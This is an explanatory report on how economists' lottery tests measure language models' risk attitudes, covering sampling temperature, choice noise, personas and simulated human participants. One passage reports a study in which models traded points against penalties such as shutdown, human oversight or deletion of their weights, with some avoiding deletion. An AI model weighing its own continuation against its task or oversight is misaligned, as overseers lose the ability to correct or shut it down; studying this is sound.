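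Helzner also tested GPT-4o at temperatures up to 1.5, but Claude only up to 1.0, the maximum Anthropic's interface allowed. Much of the evidence for GPT-4o's decline comes from its results at 1.5. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* reports a 0.98 probability that GPT-4o was more sensitive on the urns at zero than at 1.5, but only a 0.79 probability that it was more sensitive at zero than at 1.0. That report concluded that the choice of model was the dominant factor. Helzner's later paper more cautiously calls the pattern suggestive. It gives a 0.82 probability that GPT-4o's insurance slope is steeper than Claude's, and leaving out GPT-4o's results at 1.5 hardly changes that figure.

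GPT-4o's estimated s also falls much less than the softmax formula predicts for a single-token choice. If the logits were proportional to expected utility, s would be inversely proportional to temperature, so it would be infinite at zero and fall by four fifths between 0.3 and 1.5. The estimate fell by about half. Sampling is therefore probably not the only source of apparent noise. Helzner showed each question three times with the options in different positions, and a model that favours a position will seem inconsistent even at temperature zero. The statistical model also only approximates GPT-4o's beliefs about the urns, so some choices that fit those beliefs will look like mistakes. Both effects are present at every temperature and would hide most of the sampling noise when the temperature is low.

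### Why lower sensitivity is not a new risk attitude

Sensitivity is how reliably a chooser picks the option it values more, and risk attitude affects which option that is. Lower sensitivity therefore works like the higher temperature in the earlier example of the sure $10. A cautious chooser takes the safe option less often and a bold one takes it more often, although neither has changed how it values the options.

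GPT-4o's risk attitude could still have changed between temperatures of 0 and 1.5 without Helzner detecting it. His method estimates sensitivity well but gives little information about the shape of the utility function, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices. A model may avoid an urn because it is averse to the spread of payouts or because it assigns a low probability to drawing a $3 ball, and a few hundred choices barely distinguish the two explanations. When the urn's contents are unknown, the model may also avoid it because it is averse to unknown odds.

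### When temperature changes more than the noise

None of these experiments reports a shift in average risk attitude. The closest thing to a counterexample is *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, in which Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine a traveller and write down the probability that this person would fly to each of 300 US airports. They tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 in six settings. In every setting, temperature significantly changed the probability of the favourite destination, the total probability of the top five and the evenness of the whole distribution. The top five lists also became less repeatable. Their average overlap (airports on both lists divided by airports on either) was 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.81 at 1.0.

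Airports have no natural order, so choices among them can't be averaged. On an ordered list such as the six Eckel–Grossman gambles, the same flattening of the choice probabilities would pull the average choice towards the middle.

Most of the variety in the airport answers did not come from sampling. With sampling switched off, Llama 3.3 70B still gave some probability to 27 destinations from Indianapolis, compared with 32 at a temperature of 0.2. Because the model was writing out a distribution rather than drawing from one, it could produce a long list without sampling, though temperature could still change the airports and numbers it wrote.

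Temperature can also have a larger effect when the model writes text before its answer, as it does in Helzner's experiments. GPT-4o's lower sensitivity could come from noisier choices, worse assessments of the claims and urns, or both. Separating these causes would require holding the assessments fixed while varying the temperature of the choice, and then doing the reverse, which Helzner leaves to later work. His second task shows only that GPT-4o's decline also occurs outside insurance.

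### Which models still have the setting

Every model named so far in this section, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, dates from 2025 or earlier, and these experiments are becoming difficult to repeat on newer models. Reusens and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because those models do not accept a temperature of zero. Helzner's comparison of five temperatures could not be run on the recent Claude models that accept only a temperature of 1.0.

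Researchers have usually set the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers. Where developers have removed that option, researchers have to ask each question many times and estimate the choice noise along with the risk attitude. This is better practice anyway, because a single answer at temperature zero shows which option the model favours but not by how much. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still control the sampling.

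### Heating one model to imitate many people

Some researchers raise the temperature for a different reason. They want a model to stand in for a group of human participants, and model answers are usually too alike. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the estimates varied far more between individual people than between repeated runs of GPT-3.5.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found the same problem across nine published experiments on business decisions. In one, participants decided how many widgets to stock each day when demand was the sum of three dice. Models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families usually reproduced the main effect of each experiment, such as people ordering more under one payment scheme than under another, but their answers often missed the extremes and separate clusters found in the human data. Adjusting temperature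 together with truncation settings such as top-p and top-k brought the distributions closer to the human ones, and sometimes let a smaller open model match a larger proprietary one. Asking for written reasoning improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others.

A model can match the overall distribution of a population's choices without reproducing the differences between people. Suppose half of a population always takes a sure $40 and the other half always flips a coin for $100. A model that takes the $40 with probability one half produces the same totals if each simulated person answers once. If everyone answers ten times, each real person's share of safe choices is still either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation across people is 0.5. The simulated people all choose at random with the same probability, so their shares cluster around one half, with a standard deviation of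 about 0.16 (0.5 divided by the square root of 10).

Real people fall between these extremes. They do change their answers when asked again, so a faithful simulation needs some choice noise. But they also differ from one another in ways that last for months, and independent draws from one model cannot reproduce these differences at any temperature. Simulated people who remember their earlier answers are a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues kept each simulated participant's previous rounds in the prompt, so a chance decision in the first round could influence all the later ones. This does not establish whether differences that arise by chance resemble the lasting differences between people.

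Raising the temperature can also distort the average choice while making the spread more realistic. For the model from the previous section that most often chooses the safest of the six gambles, increasing the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the standard deviation of its choices from 0.9 to 1.4 gambles, but also moves the average choice from 1.57 to 2.23, towards riskier gambles. A researcher who tunes the temperature until the spread looks human may end up with a simulated group that takes too much risk. Choosing the right temperature also requires human data for comparison, which the simulation was often meant to replace.

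### What personas do instead

The usual alternative is a persona, a sentence or two in the prompt describing who is choosing. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) turned to personas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* after finding that copies of Llama 3.3 70B were too similar. Each copy, or agent, played a foraging game with nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an agent lost 10 points if attacked. The agents had to learn the odds of an attack over 120 rounds.

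Okada and colleagues summarised each player's choices with an exponent on gains and losses, where 1 means risk neutral and lower values mean risk averse. Without personas, 100 agents averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The 764 people who played the same game averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The averages are close, but the model's spread is only a little over half that of the people.

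Choice noise may explain part of that gap. The statistical fit assumed that every player, human or model, was equally noisy. If people were noisier than the agents, or varied more in how noisy they were, some of that would appear as differences in their estimated exponents. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the agents behaved more alike than people did, but weaker evidence about how much of that difference in variety comes from risk attitudes.

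Personas changed the exponent far more than chance differences between agents did. Okada and colleagues tried eight persona descriptions on 50 agents each and kept three, with average exponents of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40. The results did not always match the wording. The description they used for the risk-averse group actually described risk neutrality, since it told agents that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that they should weigh gains and losses evenly. Two of the discarded descriptions recommended caution, and every agent given either one stayed at location 1 in every round.

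The descriptions also covered the human range unevenly. Three of the eight produced exponents between 1.40 and 1.46, but none produced one between 0.70 and 1.40, where the human average of 0.74 lies. Agents within each group still made similar choices. Those told to weigh risk and safety about equally chose an average location of 4.45, with a standard deviation of 0.52, compared with 1.36 among people. Mixing the three groups therefore produces three clusters rather than a continuous range like the human one.

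Other studies found similarly blunt effects. Yee and Koh raised loss aversion from 1.12 to 3.00, above their human benchmark of 2.25, by describing an investor who finds losses particularly painful. When Reusens and colleagues described the hotel guest as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 the decision maker was female, elderly or college-educated made no detectable difference to its estimated preferences, although people's preferences did vary with such characteristics. A persona seems to work when it states the attitude the researcher wants, so the researcher has to know beforehand how that attitude is distributed among people.

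Even a group with a suitable mix of risk attitudes may not interact as people do. In the second part of the foraging game, Okada and colleagues paired the agents and sent each pair to the midpoint of its two choices. Both agents in a pair moved towards each other, as people did, but the cautious agent moved further, whereas the bolder partner did in human pairs. People also adjusted to their partner's previous move, but the agents showed no detectable adjustment. Okada and colleagues suggest that the personas may have made the agents more predictable than people, reducing the uncertainty about a partner that probably leads people to compromise.

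## Can random choice be mistaken for a risk preference, or produce one?

Research on people gives reasons to doubt that noise and risk attitude always separate as clearly as in a single-token choice. Random errors can be mistaken for a risk attitude, and imprecise perception may even cause one. Some people also randomise because they want to.

### How errors on a list pass for caution

In several earlier experiments, people who scored lower on intelligence tests looked more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that the lower scorers made more errors, and that the design of the tasks made those errors look like risk aversion.

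They gave Danish adults two lists, each with ten choices between a safe and a risky coin flip. On the first list, the safe flip paid 30 or 50 crowns, and the risky one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. On the second, the safe flip paid 25 or 45, and the risky one's higher payoff rose from 40 to 215 in different steps. Someone with r = 0.3 who never errs makes three safe choices on the first list and seven on the second.

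Suppose another person has the same r but picks at random in each row with probability e. If n is the number of safe choices without errors, the average with errors is

n(1 − e/2) + (10 − n)e/2 = n + (5 − n)e.

With e = 0.2, this person averages 3.4 safe choices on the first list and 6.6 on the second. They look more cautious than the error-free person on the first list and bolder on the second.

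The results followed this pattern. People with higher intelligence scores tended to make fewer safe choices on the first list (correlation −0.07) and more on the second (0.11). These correlations are small, but the sign also flipped among the 905 people who completed both lists. When Andersson and colleagues let the amount of noise vary with intelligence in their statistical model, lower scorers' choices were noisier but not significantly more risk averse.

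Comparisons between language models can go wrong in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B was far noisier than Gemma 4 31B in Buchanan and Foster's tests, so on a list like the first it could choose the safe option more often than Gemma even if the two had the same risk attitude. It helps to estimate noise separately, as *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) did for a betting task with coloured boxes. It estimated that Claude and DeepSeek were both strongly risk seeking, but DeepSeek's choices were close to deterministic while Claude's varied more.

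Even a separate noise estimate can be misread. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) estimates how decisively models and people choose between gains and between losses, and uses the ratio of the two estimates as a proxy for loss aversion. But when every option is a loss, doubling the weight on losses has the same effect on choices as halving the noise, so a high ratio could mean either that losses matter more to the chooser or only that its answers about losses are less noisy. Gambles that combine a gain with a loss can distinguish these explanations, because loss aversion changes which gambles the chooser accepts half the time.

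### One choice rate, two values of r

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a different problem in the standard way of estimating r, which adds random shocks to expected utilities. Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Under constant relative risk aversion, the gamble's expected utility minus the utility of the sure $5 is

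D(r) = [0.9 + 0.1 × 60^(1−r) − 5^(1−r)] / (1−r).

With logistic noise of a fixed size, the chance of taking the $5 is Λ(−D(r)).

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Chance of taking the sure $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 13% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 75% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 78% |
| 1.15 | $1.37 | 75% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 67% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 56% |

The chance of taking the $5 rises with r at first, passing one half at an r of about 0.19, but it peaks near 0.75 and then falls back towards one half, even though a more risk-averse person should take the $5 more often. An observed rate of 75 percent therefore fits both r = 0.5 and r = 1.15.

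The fall happens because, as r grows, the utility formula squeezes the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 into a narrower range while the shocks stay the same size. Measured in dollars, the preference for the sure amount gets stronger all the way down the table.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the shock to r instead. On each occasion, the person then chooses as if slightly more or less risk averse than usual, and the chance of a safe choice always rises with the person's underlying r. On data from 253 people, this method gave an r of 0.75, compared with 0.66 from the standard method. For the most risk-averse people, it gave 1.87, compared with 1.46 from the standard method.

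Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the standard method but think it has gone too far. For some pairs of gambles, it makes sense for choice probabilities to return towards one half when people are extremely cautious. If two gambles share their worst outcome and differ only in their better ones, an extremely cautious person has almost no reason to prefer either. They also found that assuming the same amount of noise for everyone compressed the estimates of r into a narrow range. Letting the noise differ between people mostly fixed this.

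This fault is in the analysis of choices, so it doesn't alter the mathematics of temperature. Buchanan and Foster avoid it with a value formula in which the gap between two options changes at a constant rate as the risk-aversion coefficient grows. A researcher who prefers constant relative risk aversion can vary the sure amount instead of relying on one choice rate. In the example, a chooser with r = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either option when the sure amount is $2.80, and one with r = 1.15 when it is $1.37, however noisy their choices are.

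### Imprecise perception as a cause of caution

Noise only hides a risk attitude in those examples, but Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that it can also create one. In their theory, people often choose between gambles using a rough impression of each amount, much as they might guess the number of dots on a screen without counting. The impression of an amount X is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on log X, with standard deviation ν. Because the scale is logarithmic, the typical error is about the same percentage of any amount.

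People also have some idea of which amounts are likely to come up. If those expectations have a standard deviation of σ on the same log scale, the best estimate gives the impression a weight of

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and gives the rest to the typical amount. Noisier impressions get less weight. The person then picks whichever option has the higher estimated expected value, with no dislike of risk at all. Faced with a probability p of winning X or a sure amount C, they gamble with probability

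Φ([log(X/C) − (1/w) log(1/p)] / (√2 ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like Λ. This equals one half when C = X × p^(1/w). Since w is below 1, the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, pX.

For a 50 percent chance of $20, the certainty equivalent is $10 if perception is exact. It falls to $9.58 when ν is a quarter of σ, to $8.41 when ν is half of σ, and to $5 when the two are equal. This caution arises because both estimates move towards the typical amount, which shrinks the ratio between them. When ν is half of σ, $20 seems only about 1.74 times as large as $10, so an even chance of winning $20 doesn't seem worth giving up a sure $10.

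To test the theory, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia students several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58 percent chance of a larger one, repeating every choice at intervals. How often the students gambled depended mainly on the ratio of the two amounts, as the theory predicts. But constant relative risk aversion also makes the preferred option depend only on that ratio, so this result doesn't show that noise is the cause. Better evidence is that students whose choices were more random were also more risk averse, and a replication by other researchers linked both tendencies to a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers. But Andersson and colleagues' lower scorers chose more randomly without being detectably more cautious, so the theory remains unsettled even for people.

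The effect may also depend on how the researcher asks the question. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) predicts that stake size matters more when people put a dollar value on a gamble than when they choose between two options. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) also allows noise to differ between choices and valuations.

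### Whether sampling noise works the same way

Khaw and colleagues contrast their theory with older ones in which a person values each option exactly and a random term is added afterwards. Sampling a single token fits the older description, because a language model computes its logits before temperature is applied and doesn't adjust them for the noise that sampling adds. Raising the temperature therefore leaves the certainty equivalent unchanged, whereas raising ν lowers it.

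When a model writes out its reasoning, some of the noise enters before the final choice, because each sampled word affects the logits that follow. That alone would not produce the kind of caution the theory describes, which comes from correcting imprecise impressions towards a typical amount. A sampling error in the reasoning could make a prize look too large as easily as too small.

A model could also represent amounts imprecisely before any sampling. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B space numbers roughly logarithmically in their internal representations, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. In comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Llama needed a difference of about 20 percent to tell which was larger, similar to people,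 though the margin of error was wide. Mistral did not show the same pattern. When the numbers were written in digits, as lottery payoffs usually are, Llama got 99.9 percent of the comparisons right.

Cacioli also altered the representations directly, but doing so in the layers where the logarithmic spacing was clearest barely changed the models' answers. The study used small models and no gambles, so it doesn't rule out an effect on risk attitudes. But any such effect would already be in the logits, so it would be present at every temperature.

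### Randomising on purpose

People sometimes want their choice to be made at random. Foster cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29 percent of participants paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. An analyst who treated their varying answers as errors would misread what they wanted.

Foster's experiments show how to look for deliberate randomisation in models. They use variants of matching pennies, in which one player picks Top or Bottom and the other picks Left or Right. In one version, the first player earns $80 for Top with Left, $20 for Bottom with Right and $10 otherwise. The second player earns $20 for Top with Right or Bottom with Left, and $10 otherwise. A predictable player loses out, so in equilibrium both use a mixed strategy, meaning they choose each action with a set probability. The first player picks Top half the time.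 The second picks Left one time in eight, so Top and Bottom each earn the first player $18.75 on average.

With reasoning on, all six models Foster tested picked Top at least 95 percent of the time when the largest prize was eight times the base prize. People had done much the same in an earlier experiment. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B calculated the equilibrium mix every time and then argued for a single action. Higher temperatures moved choices towards an even split. That is the equilibrium for the first player but not for the second player in this version, so a model sampled at high temperature can seem to be playing a mixed strategy by coincidence.

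The models also failed at Foster's simpler task of picking letters with stated probabilities. To pick a letter 10 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, a model would need a logit gap of about 2.2 in favour of the other letter. Gemma's gap was far from this. When the stated probabilities were unequal, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at every temperature Foster kept. When the models were shown their earlier choices, they produced patterns instead of random sequences. Told to choose two letters equally often, Gemma picked each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas independent coin flips would do so in only about 12.

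Access to a random-number tool cut Gemma's average error from 17.6 to 0.9 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 from 16.8 to 2.1, about as small as exact randomisation would produce with that many answers. In matching pennies, however, Gemma used the tool in only 7 percent of decisions when the largest prize was four or eight times the base. Calls to the tool are direct evidence that a model is randomising deliberately, unlike varied answers to a lottery question, which the sampler can produce on its own.

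### What random output costs the user

A user usually gets one draw from a model's possible answers, so choice noise affects the user's risk whatever the model's risk attitude. Suppose the earlier models, with certainty equivalents of $9 and $11, each choose between a sure $10 and a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing. The user receives $10 on average either way. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the $9 model choose the coin flip more often, which increases the standard deviation of the user's payoff from about $3.50 to $6.10. The same change makes the $11 model choose it less often, which reduces the standard deviation from about $9.40 to $7.90.

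Noise can expose a user to financial risk even when the prompt contains no gamble. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility*, Yu (2023) had GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model label 216,737 headlines about large US companies as positive, neutral or negative. A fixed trading rule turned the labels into daily bets for or against each company's shares, using prices from October 2021 to September 2023. Yu ran each model three times at each temperature.

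Trading on Llama's labels produced an average total return of 8.5 percent at temperature 0 and 8.8 percent at temperature 1, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.25 to 2.72 percentage points. The best run at temperature 1 returned about 11 percent and the worst about 5 percent. GPT-3.5's standard deviation hardly changed, going from 0.88 points to 0.84. Three runs are too few to measure these spreads well, and both models are long out of date. Still, Llama's wider range of returns came entirely from inconsistent labels, since the headlines and the trading rule were the same in every run. Some variation remained at temperature 0, which Yu attributes to small numerical differences in the computation. Combining several outputs reduces the variation but requires more computing.

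## Why does a lottery test not carry over directly to a language model?

Estimating choice noise separately solves a statistical problem, but a lottery test may still not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. In these tests, economists assume that participants want the money, already have some wealth, choose for themselves and haven't studied the task. They also assume that each set of answers comes from a different person. Any of these assumptions may fail for a language model.

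### Payment the model cannot receive

Economists pay participants because of induced value theory. If people want more of a reward, and the rules tie that reward to their choices, the experimenter knows what is at stake in each choice. A language model offered $40 in a prompt doesn't receive the money, so its choices aren't tied to a reward in this way.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance for such experiments, based on a review of twelve published studies and tests of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small Llama and Qwen models. It recommends describing the usual payment scheme anyway, so that the results can be compared with human ones. Mentioning hypothetical pay made no substantial difference to how consistently the four models chose. Wang and colleagues suggest that payment matters less for models because it is meant to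 discourage untruthful answers, which models have less reason to give. But Holt and Laury's participants had no obvious reason to lie about hypothetical gambles either, and they still became more cautious when large payoffs were real. Researchers cannot check a model's hypothetical answers against paid ones, as they can with a person's.

Promising money may still change a model's answers by prompting it to imitate someone who wants money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) can separate the effect of offering pay from the effect of imitating a person. It crosses an offer of pay for each correct answer with a request to simulate human behaviour, which gives four versions of the prompt, and adds a neutral one.

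Other researchers have used stakes other than money. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, attached coin costs and rewards to a model's options, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what coins mean to a model. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used outcomes that might matter to an AI system. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. The prompt included an instruction to maximise points and, in five versions, a penalty for picking 3. The penalty was reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, a shutdown or a chance that the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would be deleted. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. The intensity of the penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10, and each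 model answered 50 times at each level.

Only the deletion version involved a stated risk, with 0 meaning no chance and 10 meaning certainty. The other versions tested whether models make trade-offs at all, which a lottery test assumes. Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 showed a statistically significant link between intensity and choice. Only five (10.4 percent) met the standard for a coherent trade-off, which required a sizeable change in one direction. Another 26 showed no trade-off.

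Three of the five coherent cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 only when the chance of deletion was zero, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking it until the chance reached 50 percent. Sonnet's threshold is hard to explain as an aversion to deletion. If deletion only cancelled the three points, a risk-neutral player would stop picking 3 once the chance passed one third, because 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2. Sonnet still picked 3 at 40 percent, so it treated deletion as less bad than losing three points. It may have followed a simple rule of avoiding any outcome with at least a 50 percent chance, or treated the threat as unreal.

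The flat results are also ambiguous, because a model that always picks 3 is doing what the prompt asked. The only gradual trade-off was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. The prompt for that version described the ends of its scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently by mistake.

To test whether the models were only protecting their ability to score in later rounds, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck repeated the test and told the models it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the repeat had only 10 answers per level, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16.

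The researchers acknowledge that they could not deliver any of these outcomes. Their test therefore replaces hypothetical money with hypothetical deletion and still has no real stakes.

### Wealth the model does not have

People face a gamble with savings they already have, and those savings can greatly affect the result. In the earlier example, counting savings of 1,000 moved one cut-off for r from 0.5 to about 17. For a model, the researcher has to invent a level of wealth or leave it unstated. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks what a model would pay for a gamble if it started with $100 in capital, so the resulting certainty equivalent is that of an imaginary player with that amount.

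A model may still assume some level of wealth when the prompt leaves it out. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama's default investor profile was fairly cautious, Gemini's moderately risky and GPT's moderately aggressive. All three changed when the prompt specified an investor's age, wealth or experience. The defaults may therefore reflect different assumptions about the investor as well as different attitudes to risk.

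### Whose attitude does the answer express?

A person in a paid lottery experiment chooses for themselves. When a model answers the same question, its answer may reflect its own risk attitude, its guess at what the user would want, its guess at what people in general choose, or the textbook answer, which is usually the option with the highest expected value. In the choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100, the textbook answer is the coin flip. Any of the other three could lead the model to take the $40, so a cautious answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

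The wording of a lottery question can affect what kind of answer a model gives. "Which should I take?" calls for advice to the user, "Which would most people take?" for a prediction, and "Which is the rational choice?" for the textbook answer. "Which do you prefer?" is the natural way to ask about the model's own attitude to risk, but a model trained on human writing may answer as a person would.

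Recent models respond strongly to what they know about the user. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models what share of a client's money should go into stocks. For each of 100 US households, it changed only the client's rating of their own willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share by between 5.3 percentage points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 7.8 (Mistral Large 4). At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients. The share that similar households actually held in stocks rose by only 0.9 percentage points per rating point, so the models weren't simply predicting what such people do. Their advice depended mainly on the attitude given in the prompt, so it is weak evidence of any risk attitude of their own.

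Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that asking models to make rational decisions reduces the biases they show. Telling a model to act as a rational investor increased the share of answers based on slow, deliberate reasoning by 11.4 percent, while telling it to act as a retail investor reduced that share by 8 percent.

A model may give the textbook answer for reasons unrelated to risk. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 consistently stopped at 50 of the 100 boxes in the bomb task, which is the risk-neutral answer. But it also consistently gave half its money to a shared pot in a game where half is not the textbook answer, so it may just favour halves.

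### Predicting lottery choices in four cities

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to stand in for particular people who had answered lottery questions: 64 in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka (mainly taxi drivers) and 145 in Nanjing. They told the models each person's city, age, gender, education and income. They then estimated the risk-aversion coefficient r from the real and the simulated choices.

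| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The people GPT-4o simulated were too risk averse in all four cities, and those o1-mini simulated were too risk averse in every city except Hong Kong. The errors were large. One Sydney gamble offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50. Someone with the real respondents' risk-aversion coefficient (r = 0.42) would value it the same as a certain 7.3, while someone with the coefficient from GPT-4o's answers (r = 1.387) would value it at only 1.7.

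In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and other models simulate or predict people's choices between gambles. The models' answers were closer to expected value than the real choices were. In Song and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o's answers were further from expected value than people's. Both studies asked for a guess about people, so asking for one doesn't always produce the same bias.

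Besides asking the model to imitate someone, Song and colleagues told it that the survey measured attitudes to risk and instructed it to compare expected values, which invites the textbook answer. Prompting in Chinese also moved the estimates further from the real ones for both models in both Chinese cities. GPT-4o's r for Nanjing, for example, rose from 0.357 to 0.951.

Song and colleagues asked for each simulated choice three times and kept the majority answer, which may have affected their comparison with real people, who answered once. If a model takes the safe option 70 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will be the safe option 78 percent of the time. The simulated people's choices were therefore less noisy than the model's individual answers. Andersson and colleagues showed with their lists that a difference in noise can look like a difference in risk attitude.

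### Tasks the model has already read about

Participants in a lottery experiment have usually never seen the task, but a model may have been trained on the paper that introduced it and on the typical results. The survey in Nanjing used the same payoffs as Holt and Laury's famous list. GPT-4o's estimate was closest to the real one in Nanjing, which could be because its training data included that list, though the cities differed in many other ways.

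*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) questions an experiment in which groups of models settled on shared conventions. If the models' training data described such experiments, they could have been repeating published findings. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its answers.

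*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses varied between scenarios. It argues that a model reciting one famous experiment would not show this variation, and instead attributes the results to human habits of choice that models learned from language. This argument rules out recall of a particular result, but imitation of people remains a likely explanation.

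### A human-looking bid in the St. Petersburg game

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for imitation by changing a famous problem, the St. Petersburg game. In the original game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible n adds $1 to the expected value. Because n has no limit, the expected value is infinite, yet people typically offer only a small sum to play.

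Huang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay for a lottery. They asked each model 10 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7, and took its median bid at each temperature. At temperature 0, 25 models gave finite bids, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. These bids look like human answers, but the prompt may have influenced them. It gave "10, 20, 100" as examples of a valid reply, and the two medians match the first two examples. The study did not test other examples.

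Four altered versions of the game tested whether the models' bids would change as people's do. The first stopped the game after 20 tosses and paid 2²⁰ dollars if none was heads. Its expected value is $21, with $20 from the 20 possible winning tosses and $1 from the all-tails outcome. At temperature zero, 25 models bid exactly $21, and at 0.7, 26 did (these counts include any infinite or impossible bids).

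This pattern cannot come from a stable risk attitude. The shortened game never pays more than the full game and sometimes pays less, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid more for it. At a temperature of 0.7, the counts imply that at least eleven models bid $10 or less for the full game but tracked the $21 limit in the shortened one. A player with constant relative risk aversion and no other wealth who bids $10 for the full game has an r of about 0.22 and would bid about $9.50 for the shortened game.

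In another version, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. People can reasonably pay more per game when they play many times, but 15 models at temperature zero and 13 at temperature 0.7 bid $100 per game, the most the budget allowed. A third version compared a player with $100 to one with $10,000. At both temperatures, only five models raised their bid with wealth while staying clearly within the budget, thirteen made extreme bids, such as the player's entire wealth, and ten fell between these two groups.

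The fourth version assigned the model a job in Washington as a produce sorter (average pay about $37,000), a nurse ($119,000) or an information systems manager ($235,000). Bids rose with income in four models at temperature zero and in six at 0.7. This is weaker evidence than the results of the shortened game, because the researchers based the expected human pattern on earlier research instead of asking people the same questions. A job title is also only a vague guide to someone's savings.

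Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt had a limited effect. Across the 28 models and four altered versions, it raised the number of human-like patterns at temperature zero from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left 73 results in the same category. Instruction tuning did more to lower bids than to make the patterns human-like. In three pairs of Qwen models, the tuned version bid less than its base model in 25 of 48 comparisons at temperature zero, but the number of human-like patterns rose only from two to five out of 42.

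Models don't simply bid the expected value either. When Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models for the expected value of the original game before asking for a bid, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids. A plausible explanation is that models bid the expected value when it is a usable number, as in the shortened game, and otherwise bid a conventional small sum. The researchers excluded models that got the expected value wrong, so the test also favoured models that can do the calculation. They switched off written reasoning for most of the remaining models. About 3.3 percent of runs ended in a refusal, too few to explain the main results.

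### Many answers from one model

In a human experiment, 100 answers usually come from 100 people and reflect lasting differences between them. Sampling one model 100 times doesn't capture those differences, even if the spread of answers looks human. Wang and colleagues found that, across five decisions in games, the standard deviation of answers averaged 22 percent of the possible range for the small Llama model, 23 percent for people and only 5 percent for GPT-4o. The shape of the distribution can reveal the difference between people and models. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that human answers often form several peaks, which suggests distinct groups, while model answers usually form one.

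### Adapting the six-gamble task

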